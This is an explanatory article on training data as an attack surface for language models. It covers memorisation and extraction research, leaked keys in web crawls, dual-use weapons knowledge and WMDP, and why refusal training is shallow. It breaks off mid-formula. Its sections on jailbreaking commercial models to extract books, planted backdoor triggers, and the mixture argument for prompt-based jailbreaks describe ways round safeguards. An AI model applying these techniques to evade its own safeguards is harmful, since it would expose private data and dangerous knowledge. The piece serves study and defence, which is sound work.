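# Training data as an attack surface in language models: harmful patterns learned from data and how to defend against them

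## How a language model learns from data, and why this widens its attack surface

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, the opening of a letter or a half-finished piece of software, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and the AI agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision all run on such models. To build one, a developer collects an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts that text well.

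This procedure gives the model its abilities, its habits and some of the exact sentences it can reproduce. It also gives the model things its developer did not want, including private details, instructions for doing serious harm, careless programming, hostile characters, and sometimes behaviour that an attacker deliberately put into the data. A harmful learned pattern is anything a model took from its training data that can cause harm.

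### Tokens, weights and the next-token loss

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The model then performs a long series of arithmetic operations, such as multiplication and addition, on the tokens and a set of numbers called weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The larger models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training changes only the weights, which start with random values and at first produce useless probabilities.

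The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If this probability is 1, its logarithm is zero and so is the loss, and the loss grows as the probability falls. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts the weight a little in that direction.

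Suppose a hundred programming tutorials in the training data look up a customer in a database, and at one point the code can continue in only two ways. In 70 of the tutorials, the code pastes whatever the customer typed straight into the database command. This is a well-known flaw called SQL injection, which lets a malicious customer type commands of their own. The other 30 use a placeholder, which is safe. If the model gives the unsafe version a probability $p$, its average loss at this point is $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the safe version a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 1.64, and training would adjust its weights to make the unsafe version more likely. The same arithmetic applies if the text contains a stranger's telephone number, a recipe for a poison or the speech of a fictional murderer, because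 the formula has no term for safety, truth or decency.

Real models do not match frequencies this neatly, partly because their predictions depend on all the preceding text. A tutorial that opens with a security warning makes the placeholder more probable, since people who write such openings tend to write safer code. The model thus also learns how text varies with the kind of person who writes it.

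A model can learn something from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its training documents were in English with occasional scraps of French, yet users could get some basic French out of it. The main subject of a training set is therefore a weak guide to what a model learned from it.

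### From web crawl to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in this huge body of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the text as large in quantity and low in quality. It cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 60,000 years to read that many.

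Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. The training that turns it into an assistant or agent is called post-training. In OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, the developer first trains the base model on a small set of carefully written ideal answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, and training adjusts its weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Whoever builds a product on the resulting model may then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) and connect it to documents and tools.

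Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that post-training simply brings them into a usable form. The second claim is probably too strong by now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although these include using more computing power when the model answers, which doesn't change the weights. The first claim matters more for security, because post-training can teach a model to decline a request while the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers target post-training interventions to recover what those interventions suppress.

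How easily an attacker can do so depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer offers access through an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer can then filter both the input and the output, though Rathi and Radford point out that people have found easy ways past those filters too. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it without filters and train the refusals away. Some companies, however, sell fine-tuning through an API, which gives customers some control over the weights too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can also develop a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its restrictions) on an open-weight model and then use it successfully against a closed one.

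### What an attack surface is, and what a model adds to it

In software security, a system's attack surface is the set of all points through which an attacker can influence the system or get something out of it. In an online shop, the entry points for data include the login form, the search box and the upload button, and the exit points include web pages, e-mails, error messages and logs. The attack surface also includes untrusted data, which are easier to overlook. For example, a product review is stored in the shop's own database, but a stranger wrote it, and the program will read it again later.

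The concept of an attack surface is useful because it makes security a finite job. An auditor lists the entry points, follows the data from each one through the code, and looks for lines where something can go wrong. If a line pastes a customer's input directly into a database command, a programmer fixes the vulnerability by using a placeholder instead.

This method fails when the system contains a language model. An auditor can read all the code that runs the model without learning what the model will write, because that depends on the weights. The weights contain no line with a rule about database commands, so there is no line to correct. The auditor can test the model on sample inputs, but that doesn't show what it will do on inputs nobody tried.

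Another difficulty is that strangers' data shape a language model's behaviour, whereas in the online shop strangers supply data but employees write the program. Vassilev and colleagues call the scale and diversity of web data "a large potential attack surface". In their example, a dataset consists of a list of web addresses, and an attacker buys some of the listed domains and changes what they serve. Post-training has the same problem, since developers may collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people. Often one organisation gathers the data, another trains the model and a third builds the application, so the firm answerable to the customer may know the least about the training text.

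Training data is therefore untrusted data in the traditional sense, except that the system took it in long before the application existed. Most of the people who wrote it were not attackers, but their mistakes can still add to the attack surface. If a popular model tends to repeat a mistake from a careless tutorial, an attacker who knows this can look for the same mistake in software built with that model.

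### A clean application and five things it may still contain

A language model can carry any of five kinds of harmful learned pattern even if the application around it passes a thorough security audit. For example, a company might build a coding assistant that sends a programmer's request and the relevant files to a model obtained from a supplier, then displays the code that comes back. Security auditors could check the application line by line and correctly find that access rights are in order, the libraries are up to date and the source code contains no passwords, while the model still carries such a pattern.

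- Memorised text: the right opening lines may draw out a password or a home address that stood on some page in the training data.
- Dangerous knowledge: the weights may hold what a user needs in order to write malicious software or, further from the assistant's purpose, to grow a pathogen.
- Bad habits and prejudices: the assistant may paste user input into database commands because so many tutorials do, or write a program for sorting job applications that puts certain names lower.
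- Malicious characters: fiction and the web are full of villains to imitate, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples may bring one forward.
- Planted triggers: an attacker may have arranged the training data so that the assistant works properly until a certain phrase turns up in a file, and then writes code with a hole in it.

### How NIST and OWASP classify these risks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants. An attacker may try to make a system unavailable, make it produce output that serves the attacker (an integrity violation), obtain private information, or bypass the owner's restrictions (misuse). Supply chain attacks, such as offering a doctored model for download, are another group.

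The other common reference comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of the most serious software risks. For the 2026 edition of its list for language model applications, OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts and thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories in order:

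1. Prompt injection (input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend)
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools or permissions than the task needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (running up the owner's computing costs)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the instructions that an application gives its model)
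9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer that feeds documents to the model)
10. Improper output handling (passing the model's output unchecked to other software)

The five kinds of harmful learned pattern fit these schemes unevenly.

| Harmful learned pattern | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) | OWASP list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure |
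| Dangerous knowledge | Only where someone gets round a restriction (misuse) | No category; jailbreaks come under prompt injection |
| Bad habits and prejudices | Out of scope unless an attacker caused them | In part, under misinformation and supply chain |
| Malicious characters | No entry; role-play appears as a jailbreak technique | No category; deliberate subversion of fine-tuning comes under poisoning |
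| Planted triggers | Data, backdoor and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning; supply chain |

Both documents directly address memorised text and planted triggers, which have recognisable attackers. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says that triggers can't be patched, so the owner has to check the data again, retrain the model or replace it.

The NIST taxonomy has gaps because it covers only attacks. It expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It includes insecure code that results from poisoning, but not insecure code that a model learns from careless tutorials. Dangerous knowledge can also fall outside it, because the taxonomy defines misuse as circumventing a restriction. If an open-weight model has no restrictions, a user who asks it for help with a weapon has not carried out an attack under this definition, whatever the user does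 next. The index lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity violations, which presuppose an attacker with an aim. This category therefore excludes a malicious character that a model learns from ordinary fiction and that surfaces after clumsy fine-tuning.

OWASP's definition is somewhat broader. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* quotes the current poisoning entry as covering manipulation by an adversary "(or unsafe process)", which seems to include accidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning. Other harmful learned patterns are spread across several entries. HackerDNA places invented software packages under supply chain, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, included insecure code among its examples, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*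 lists biased data among the causes of misinformation in the new edition. Bias therefore appears mainly as a source of wrong answers, and hardly as a harm to the people it concerns. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in their 2025 edition but dropped both in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

According to Invicti, the community's vote counts for three quarters of the ranking in the OWASP list and incident data for one quarter, so the order is not a reliable measure of how much harm each pattern does. The data come from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation, which voters placed near the bottom, would have ranked near the top. OWASP attributes prompt injection's low rank in the incident data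 to successful defence, which is plausible but hard to check. Vulnerability databases also record faults in products, so they are unlikely to include a model's prejudiced ranking or its helpful answer about a pathogen.

OWASP's general advice, which Invicti quotes, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. This is sensible where the damage requires a tool or a permission that the designer can withhold. The coding assistant is a harder case because its purpose is to write code, and a vulnerable database command comes through the same output as every good suggestion.

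## Memorised text that can be recovered from a model

Training can lead a language model to reproduce a passage from its data word for word. A model has memorised a passage if it gives those exact words a much higher probability than good knowledge of the language and the subject would explain. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage. The weights make each next token of the passage very probable, rather than storing the text as a file.

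### The 50-token test

Researchers usually measure memorisation by taking 100 consecutive tokens of known training text and giving the model the first 50 (about 38 words of English prose). They count the passage as extractable if the model outputs the other 50 exactly. In most studies the model decodes greedily, always outputting the most probable token, so the same opening always gets the same continuation and one attempt is enough. The test assumes that the tester has the opening. Many attackers don't, but some do. For example, an attacker may know how a certain kind of file begins and want the password further down.

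Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, misses some passages that a model has memorised well. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight research model. Its greedy continuation matched the training text for 36 tokens. The next correct token had only the second-highest probability, so greedy decoding picked the wrong one and never returned to the text. Many commercial systems instead pick each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. With this kind of sampling, the model produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about one attempt in six.

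Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need. The probability $q$ that one attempt yields the passage $s_1, \dots, s_k$ after an opening $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

One attempt fails with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. The attacker gets the passage at least once with probability

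$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q = 0.001$, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, in 1,000 attempts and about 95% in 3,000.

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can calculate $q$ in one pass, without generating anything. An attacker who sees only text has to keep trying, but can often recognise success by checking, for example, a card number or a telephone number elsewhere. Limiting each customer's requests helps by keeping $n$ small.

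### What makes a model memorise more

Language models can memorise more of their training data than early results suggested. In 2021 researchers identified about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. They mostly let the model write freely and then looked for matches. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead prompted models with their training text, and estimated that one with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its dataset, the Pile.

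They then measured how model size, repetition and context length affected extraction. Their sample deliberately contained many repeated passages, so the percentages are good for comparisons but much too high for the dataset as a whole. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages that occurred more often in the data were more likely to be extracted, with a steady rise between 2 copies and 900. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

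Larger models are better at predicting any text, so better prediction alone might have explained the effect of size. To check, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

A model can memorise text that isn't repeated in its training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used a benchmark of 100-token sequences that each occur only once in the Pile. They generated 20 continuations for each opening and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. With the best settings, a model with 1.3 billion weights completed 50.7% of the sequences exactly. The benchmark must favour text that is easy to memorise, since the estimate for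 the whole Pile is nearer 1%. Some of the sequences may also have close variants elsewhere in the data. Still, a developer can't assume that a text is safe from extraction because it appears only once.

In the same experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues tried a range of statistical methods that attackers could use to pick the true training text out of the candidates when they cannot check their results elsewhere. Most did little better than taking the most probable candidate.

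### Memory or a good guess

A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, therefore argue that a claim of extraction needs a comparison with similar text that can't have been in the training data. One earlier method searched for a short string of tokens that would make a model output a well-known quotation, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. The search succeeded for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

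In their main experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data and 5,000 from articles dated after it. When the model had to supply only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was just predictable prose. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single newer passage that the model completed turned out to be in the training data after all.

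So the 50-token test remains valid, and studies that count much shorter matches probably overstate memorisation. Other researchers argue that extraction proves little because models can complete texts that were never in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that those researchers overlooked near-duplicates of the texts in the data. Their own method controls only false alarms, so a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights.

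It also separates what a model has memorised from what an attacker could extract. To test Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, the researchers compared books in the training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage original to the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but some of those passages have probabilities so low that an attacker sending a thousand requests a second would need several times the age of the universe to recover them. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could be 95% sure of recovering passages that cover 12.3% of the book.

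The smaller figure is a better guide to what someone could obtain by repeatedly sampling through an API. It is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can search the probabilities systematically.

### Near copies

An exact-match test for memorised text misses a copy with one misplaced comma, even though that copy can reveal the same private information. Near copies are hard to count because there are so many. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two places. Estimating by sampling how likely the model is to produce any of them can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

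Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a much cheaper way. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 likeliest next tokens, keeps the best 20 of the results and repeats this to the end of the passage. It then adds up the probabilities of all the finished continuations that lie within five token edits of the true text. The sum is a lower bound on the real probability and costs about as much as 20 samples. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share that counted as extractable depended heavily on the test:

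| Test | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test, at the top left, thus found less than a quarter of what the broadest test found. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages could be extracted from Llama 2 70B only as near copies. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text under the sampling scheme, often because of a difference as small as a space beside a dash. An output filter that looks for exact copies would miss these near copies. Near copies matter less for passwords and keys, since a key with one wrong character doesn't work.

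### Whole books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model add refusal training and filters, and a chatbot doesn't ordinarily continue a text the way a base model does. Whether extraction would survive all this was an open question until Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried it on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to carry on, and kept asking for more. They supplied no further text from the book. Two of the models refused at first, and the researchers used a simple automated jailbreak on them. To measure success they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

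| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The table should not be read as a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its low figure mainly reflects refusals, and the model may have memorised a good deal more text than was recovered. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and failed with every model.

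Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Famous novels are also close to the best case for an attacker because the web has many copies and quotations of them, so the result can't be generalised to a record that appeared on a single page. The result does show that the safeguards had left the memorised text in the models. For example, Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off some of Gemini's answers until the researchers changed their settings and how they asked. They told the companies about the procedure in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

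### Keys and personal data in web crawls

Attackers are more likely to want credentials from a model than the text of a novel. Many programs identify themselves to an online service with an API key, a secret string that works like a password, and careless developers write these keys directly into web pages. Joe Leon of Truffle Security, a firm that makes a scanner for leaked secrets, ran the scanner on the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the scanner found 11,908 secrets that still worked when tested, spread over 2.76 million pages.

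The title overstates the evidence. Leon searched the raw crawl, and DeepSeek, like other developers, may have filtered out some of those pages before training. He also did not test whether any model would output the keys. The repetition is still worrying because repetition strongly increases memorisation. Of the secrets he found, 63% occurred on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A long random key is also unpredictable, so a model that outputs a working one has almost certainly memorised it, even if the key is much shorter than 50 tokens.

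Scraped collections also commonly contain personal data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large dataset of web images and captions called DataComp CommonPool, found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. The dataset is used to train models that handle images, but text crawls draw on the same web. The audit also notes that a model trained on personal data won't necessarily leak them.

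Private source code can get into the data when someone publishes a repository by mistake, or when a company fine-tunes a model on its own programs. Context matters most in these cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reportedly reproduced memorised code mainly when the prompt already contained long excerpts very similar to it. They suggested that developers could reduce the risk by limiting prompt length, but this is hardly practical for today's coding assistants, which need to read whole files, often many of them.

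### Removing duplicates and scrubbing personal data

Repetition drives memorisation, so the obvious remedy is to remove duplicates from the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a large open-weight model. The company started with 245 billion web pages and kept one copy of each identical text, which left 97 billion documents. To find near-duplicates, it computed a short signature for each document, with similar documents getting similar signatures. It then compared the likely pairs more closely. Removing the near-duplicates cut the remaining tokens in the English and technical parts of the collection by 52.6%.

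Deduplication of this kind prevents the worst cases, in which a model is trained on the same page thousands of times. Some repetition remains because developers train on their best data more than once. Beam's training went through its code data 2.32 times on average. Carlini and colleagues found that models do output passages with only a few copies in the training data, though rarely, and concluded that deduplication can't fully prevent leaks.

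Reflection's software compares whole documents, so it can also miss a key repeated across pages that are not near-duplicates. For example, a web agency may paste the same key into hundreds of otherwise different client sites, and every copy would stay in the data. The same goes for a telephone number that appears in many different articles.

Scrubbing, or finding and deleting the sensitive strings themselves, addresses this more directly. Reflection AI scrubbed sensitive personal data from all of Beam's pretraining text. Software can find card numbers and the more common types of key fairly well because they have a recognisable format. A password in a forum post has no such format, and an address may be private in one document and a shop's contact details in another.

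A more principled approach is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can change the finished model. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2022 that it was slow and expensive and generally produced worse models. It also gives little protection to text that occurs many times, because the guarantee covers only one example, and the other copies remain in the training data.

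Cancelling a credential makes it harmless in every model that has memorised it, including models already downloaded. Leon's firm worked with the services whose customers were most affected to revoke or replace several thousand keys. People whose passport numbers and résumés are in the same kind of data have no remedy this simple.

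## Dangerous knowledge and the attempts to suppress it after pretraining

Dual-use knowledge, such as how a virus enters a cell, has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Unlike a leaked key, it cannot be cancelled. Models learn it from ordinary documents. Medical researchers publish papers on engineered viruses because such viruses can carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Security engineers put intrusion tools and their manuals on GitHub so that others can test their own networks. Chemistry textbooks explain how to make and purify compounds, some of them toxic. To predict this text well, a model has to give a high probability to the right reagent, command or temperature.

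Unlike a memorised passage, knowledge of this kind doesn't depend on one wording. Twenty papers may describe the same laboratory technique in twenty ways, and the model can then explain it in a sentence that appears in none of them. The 50-token test won't detect such knowledge, and removing duplicates won't prevent the model from learning it. The model may also combine details from separate papers, each harmless enough to publish alone.

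### The WMDP benchmark

A public test of weapons knowledge can't contain the dangerous knowledge, or the test would serve as a manual. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests knowledge close to the dangerous part. The original version of WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer intrusion, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers also use a smaller version, which has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer intrusion and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge.

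The specialists who wrote the questions began with the steps an attacker must take. For a cyberattack, these are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control. The specialists then looked for knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous knowledge. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, because removing it would make a model less useful to honest people without making it safer.

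At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. During this work, Li and colleagues judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish and kept them private. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers suppressed the models' biology knowledge. The public questions therefore seem to track more hazardous knowledge reasonably well, although the private ones came from the same process and had the same format.

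Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores near this level probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan, and it can sometimes pick the right option from clues in the wording. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions in early 2024.

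### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A model's high score on a biology test isn't enough to show that it can make a beginner competent in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work, in the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs that normally block dangerous biology questions.

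The tasks modelled reverse genetics, one of the WMDP topics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several transfers, assemble two rings of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants received the goals without instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

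Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. In a pooled analysis, which they planned only after seeing the low completion rates, they estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people without one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

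This result rules out a very large average effect, but the effect could still be large enough to be useful. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In the participants' chats, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. Participants who had access to models ordered their first materials sooner than those who didn't, but were about equally likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them without contaminating them.

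A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as buying materials, equipping a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But the models are more than a year old, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What developers now conclude about their own models

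Developers' assessments have become more worrying since the trial. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. In June 2026 Anthropic went further, writing that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

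In September Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need for a new kind of weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that this second conclusion is based mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get such help from the model and found its judgement and ideas inadequate. Failure in such an exercise is weaker evidence than success, because a more skilful tester might have got more help from the model.

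Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

These judgements don't contradict the laboratory trial, because the trial measured what ordinary beginners achieved with mid-2025 models, while developers try to estimate how much newer models could help a motivated person. No published trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' has tested the 2026 models in a laboratory.

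Computer intrusion needs no laboratory, and a model with the right tools can carry out the attack itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The WMDP questions on common intrusion tools measure little of what a model at this level can do.

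Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. This arrangement only makes sense if Fable still contains the dangerous knowledge behind its safeguards. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a stricter version, in which ordinary customers would get a model with the knowledge removed and only vetted customers would get the original.

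### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and has long been the main safeguard inside the model. The developer adds harmful requests paired with polite refusals to the post-training data, and trains the model to reduce the next-token loss on the refusals. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model gives refusals of such requests high scores. Both procedures make refusals more probable, but neither tests whether the model could still have answered. The model therefore learns to connect signs of a harmful request with the beginning of a refusal, and the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights.

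*Jailbroken* (Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, 2023) argues that some jailbreaks work because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did. Pretraining text includes many languages, file formats, codes and styles, so a model can understand a request in any of them. The refusal examples are far fewer and mostly look like ordinary questions. If a request has a form that appeared only in pretraining, the model may be able to answer it without having learned to refuse it. Developers can add more forms to the refusal data, and newer models probably generalise better from the examples they get. But more capable models also understand more unusual forms, so developers have more to cover.

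Another explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made this case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The probability of a harmful answer to a request $x$ is the probability of its opening, $o$, multiplied by the probability of the rest, $r$, once the opening is there:

$$p(o, r \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, o)$$

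Suppose that before refusal training, the model has a 0.9 probability of starting to comply and, once it has started, a 0.8 probability of giving a usable answer. The overall probability of a usable answer is then 0.72. If training cuts the probability of a compliant start to 0.001 but leaves the 0.8 unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.0008. The model would do very well in a test, but anyone who can make its answer begin with compliance would still get a usable answer four times out of five.

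Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differed from their base models mainly in the early tokens of their answers. They proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that the model also becomes less likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started. This should make a model harder to jailbreak, but it still trains only what the model writes, and the dangerous knowledge can remain.

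### The mixture argument

Could enough refusal training make jailbreaks impossible? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't, as long as any bad behaviour survives. They treat the model as a blend of a well-behaved part, $P_+$, and a badly behaved part, $P_-$. Each part assigns probabilities to whole texts, and the bad part has a small weight $\alpha$:

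$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ applies before the model has read anything. A prompt $s$ changes it, because some text is more typical of one part than of the other. If $w$ is the weight of the bad part after the prompt, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If a bad part has a weight of 0.001, the odds are 999 to 1 against it. Each time an attacker writes a sentence that the bad part is three times as likely to produce as the good part, the odds in favour of the bad part triple. Seven such sentences multiply those odds by $3^7 = 2{,}187$, to about 2.19 to 1, which gives the bad part a weight of about 69%. After ten sentences, its weight would be about 98%.

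Making the bad part rarer does little to stop an attacker. If training cuts its weight from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker needs only six or seven more sentences, because each sentence triples the odds of the bad part.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. They also assume that each sentence written by the bad part favours it, on average, by more than $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale. A prompt of

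$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

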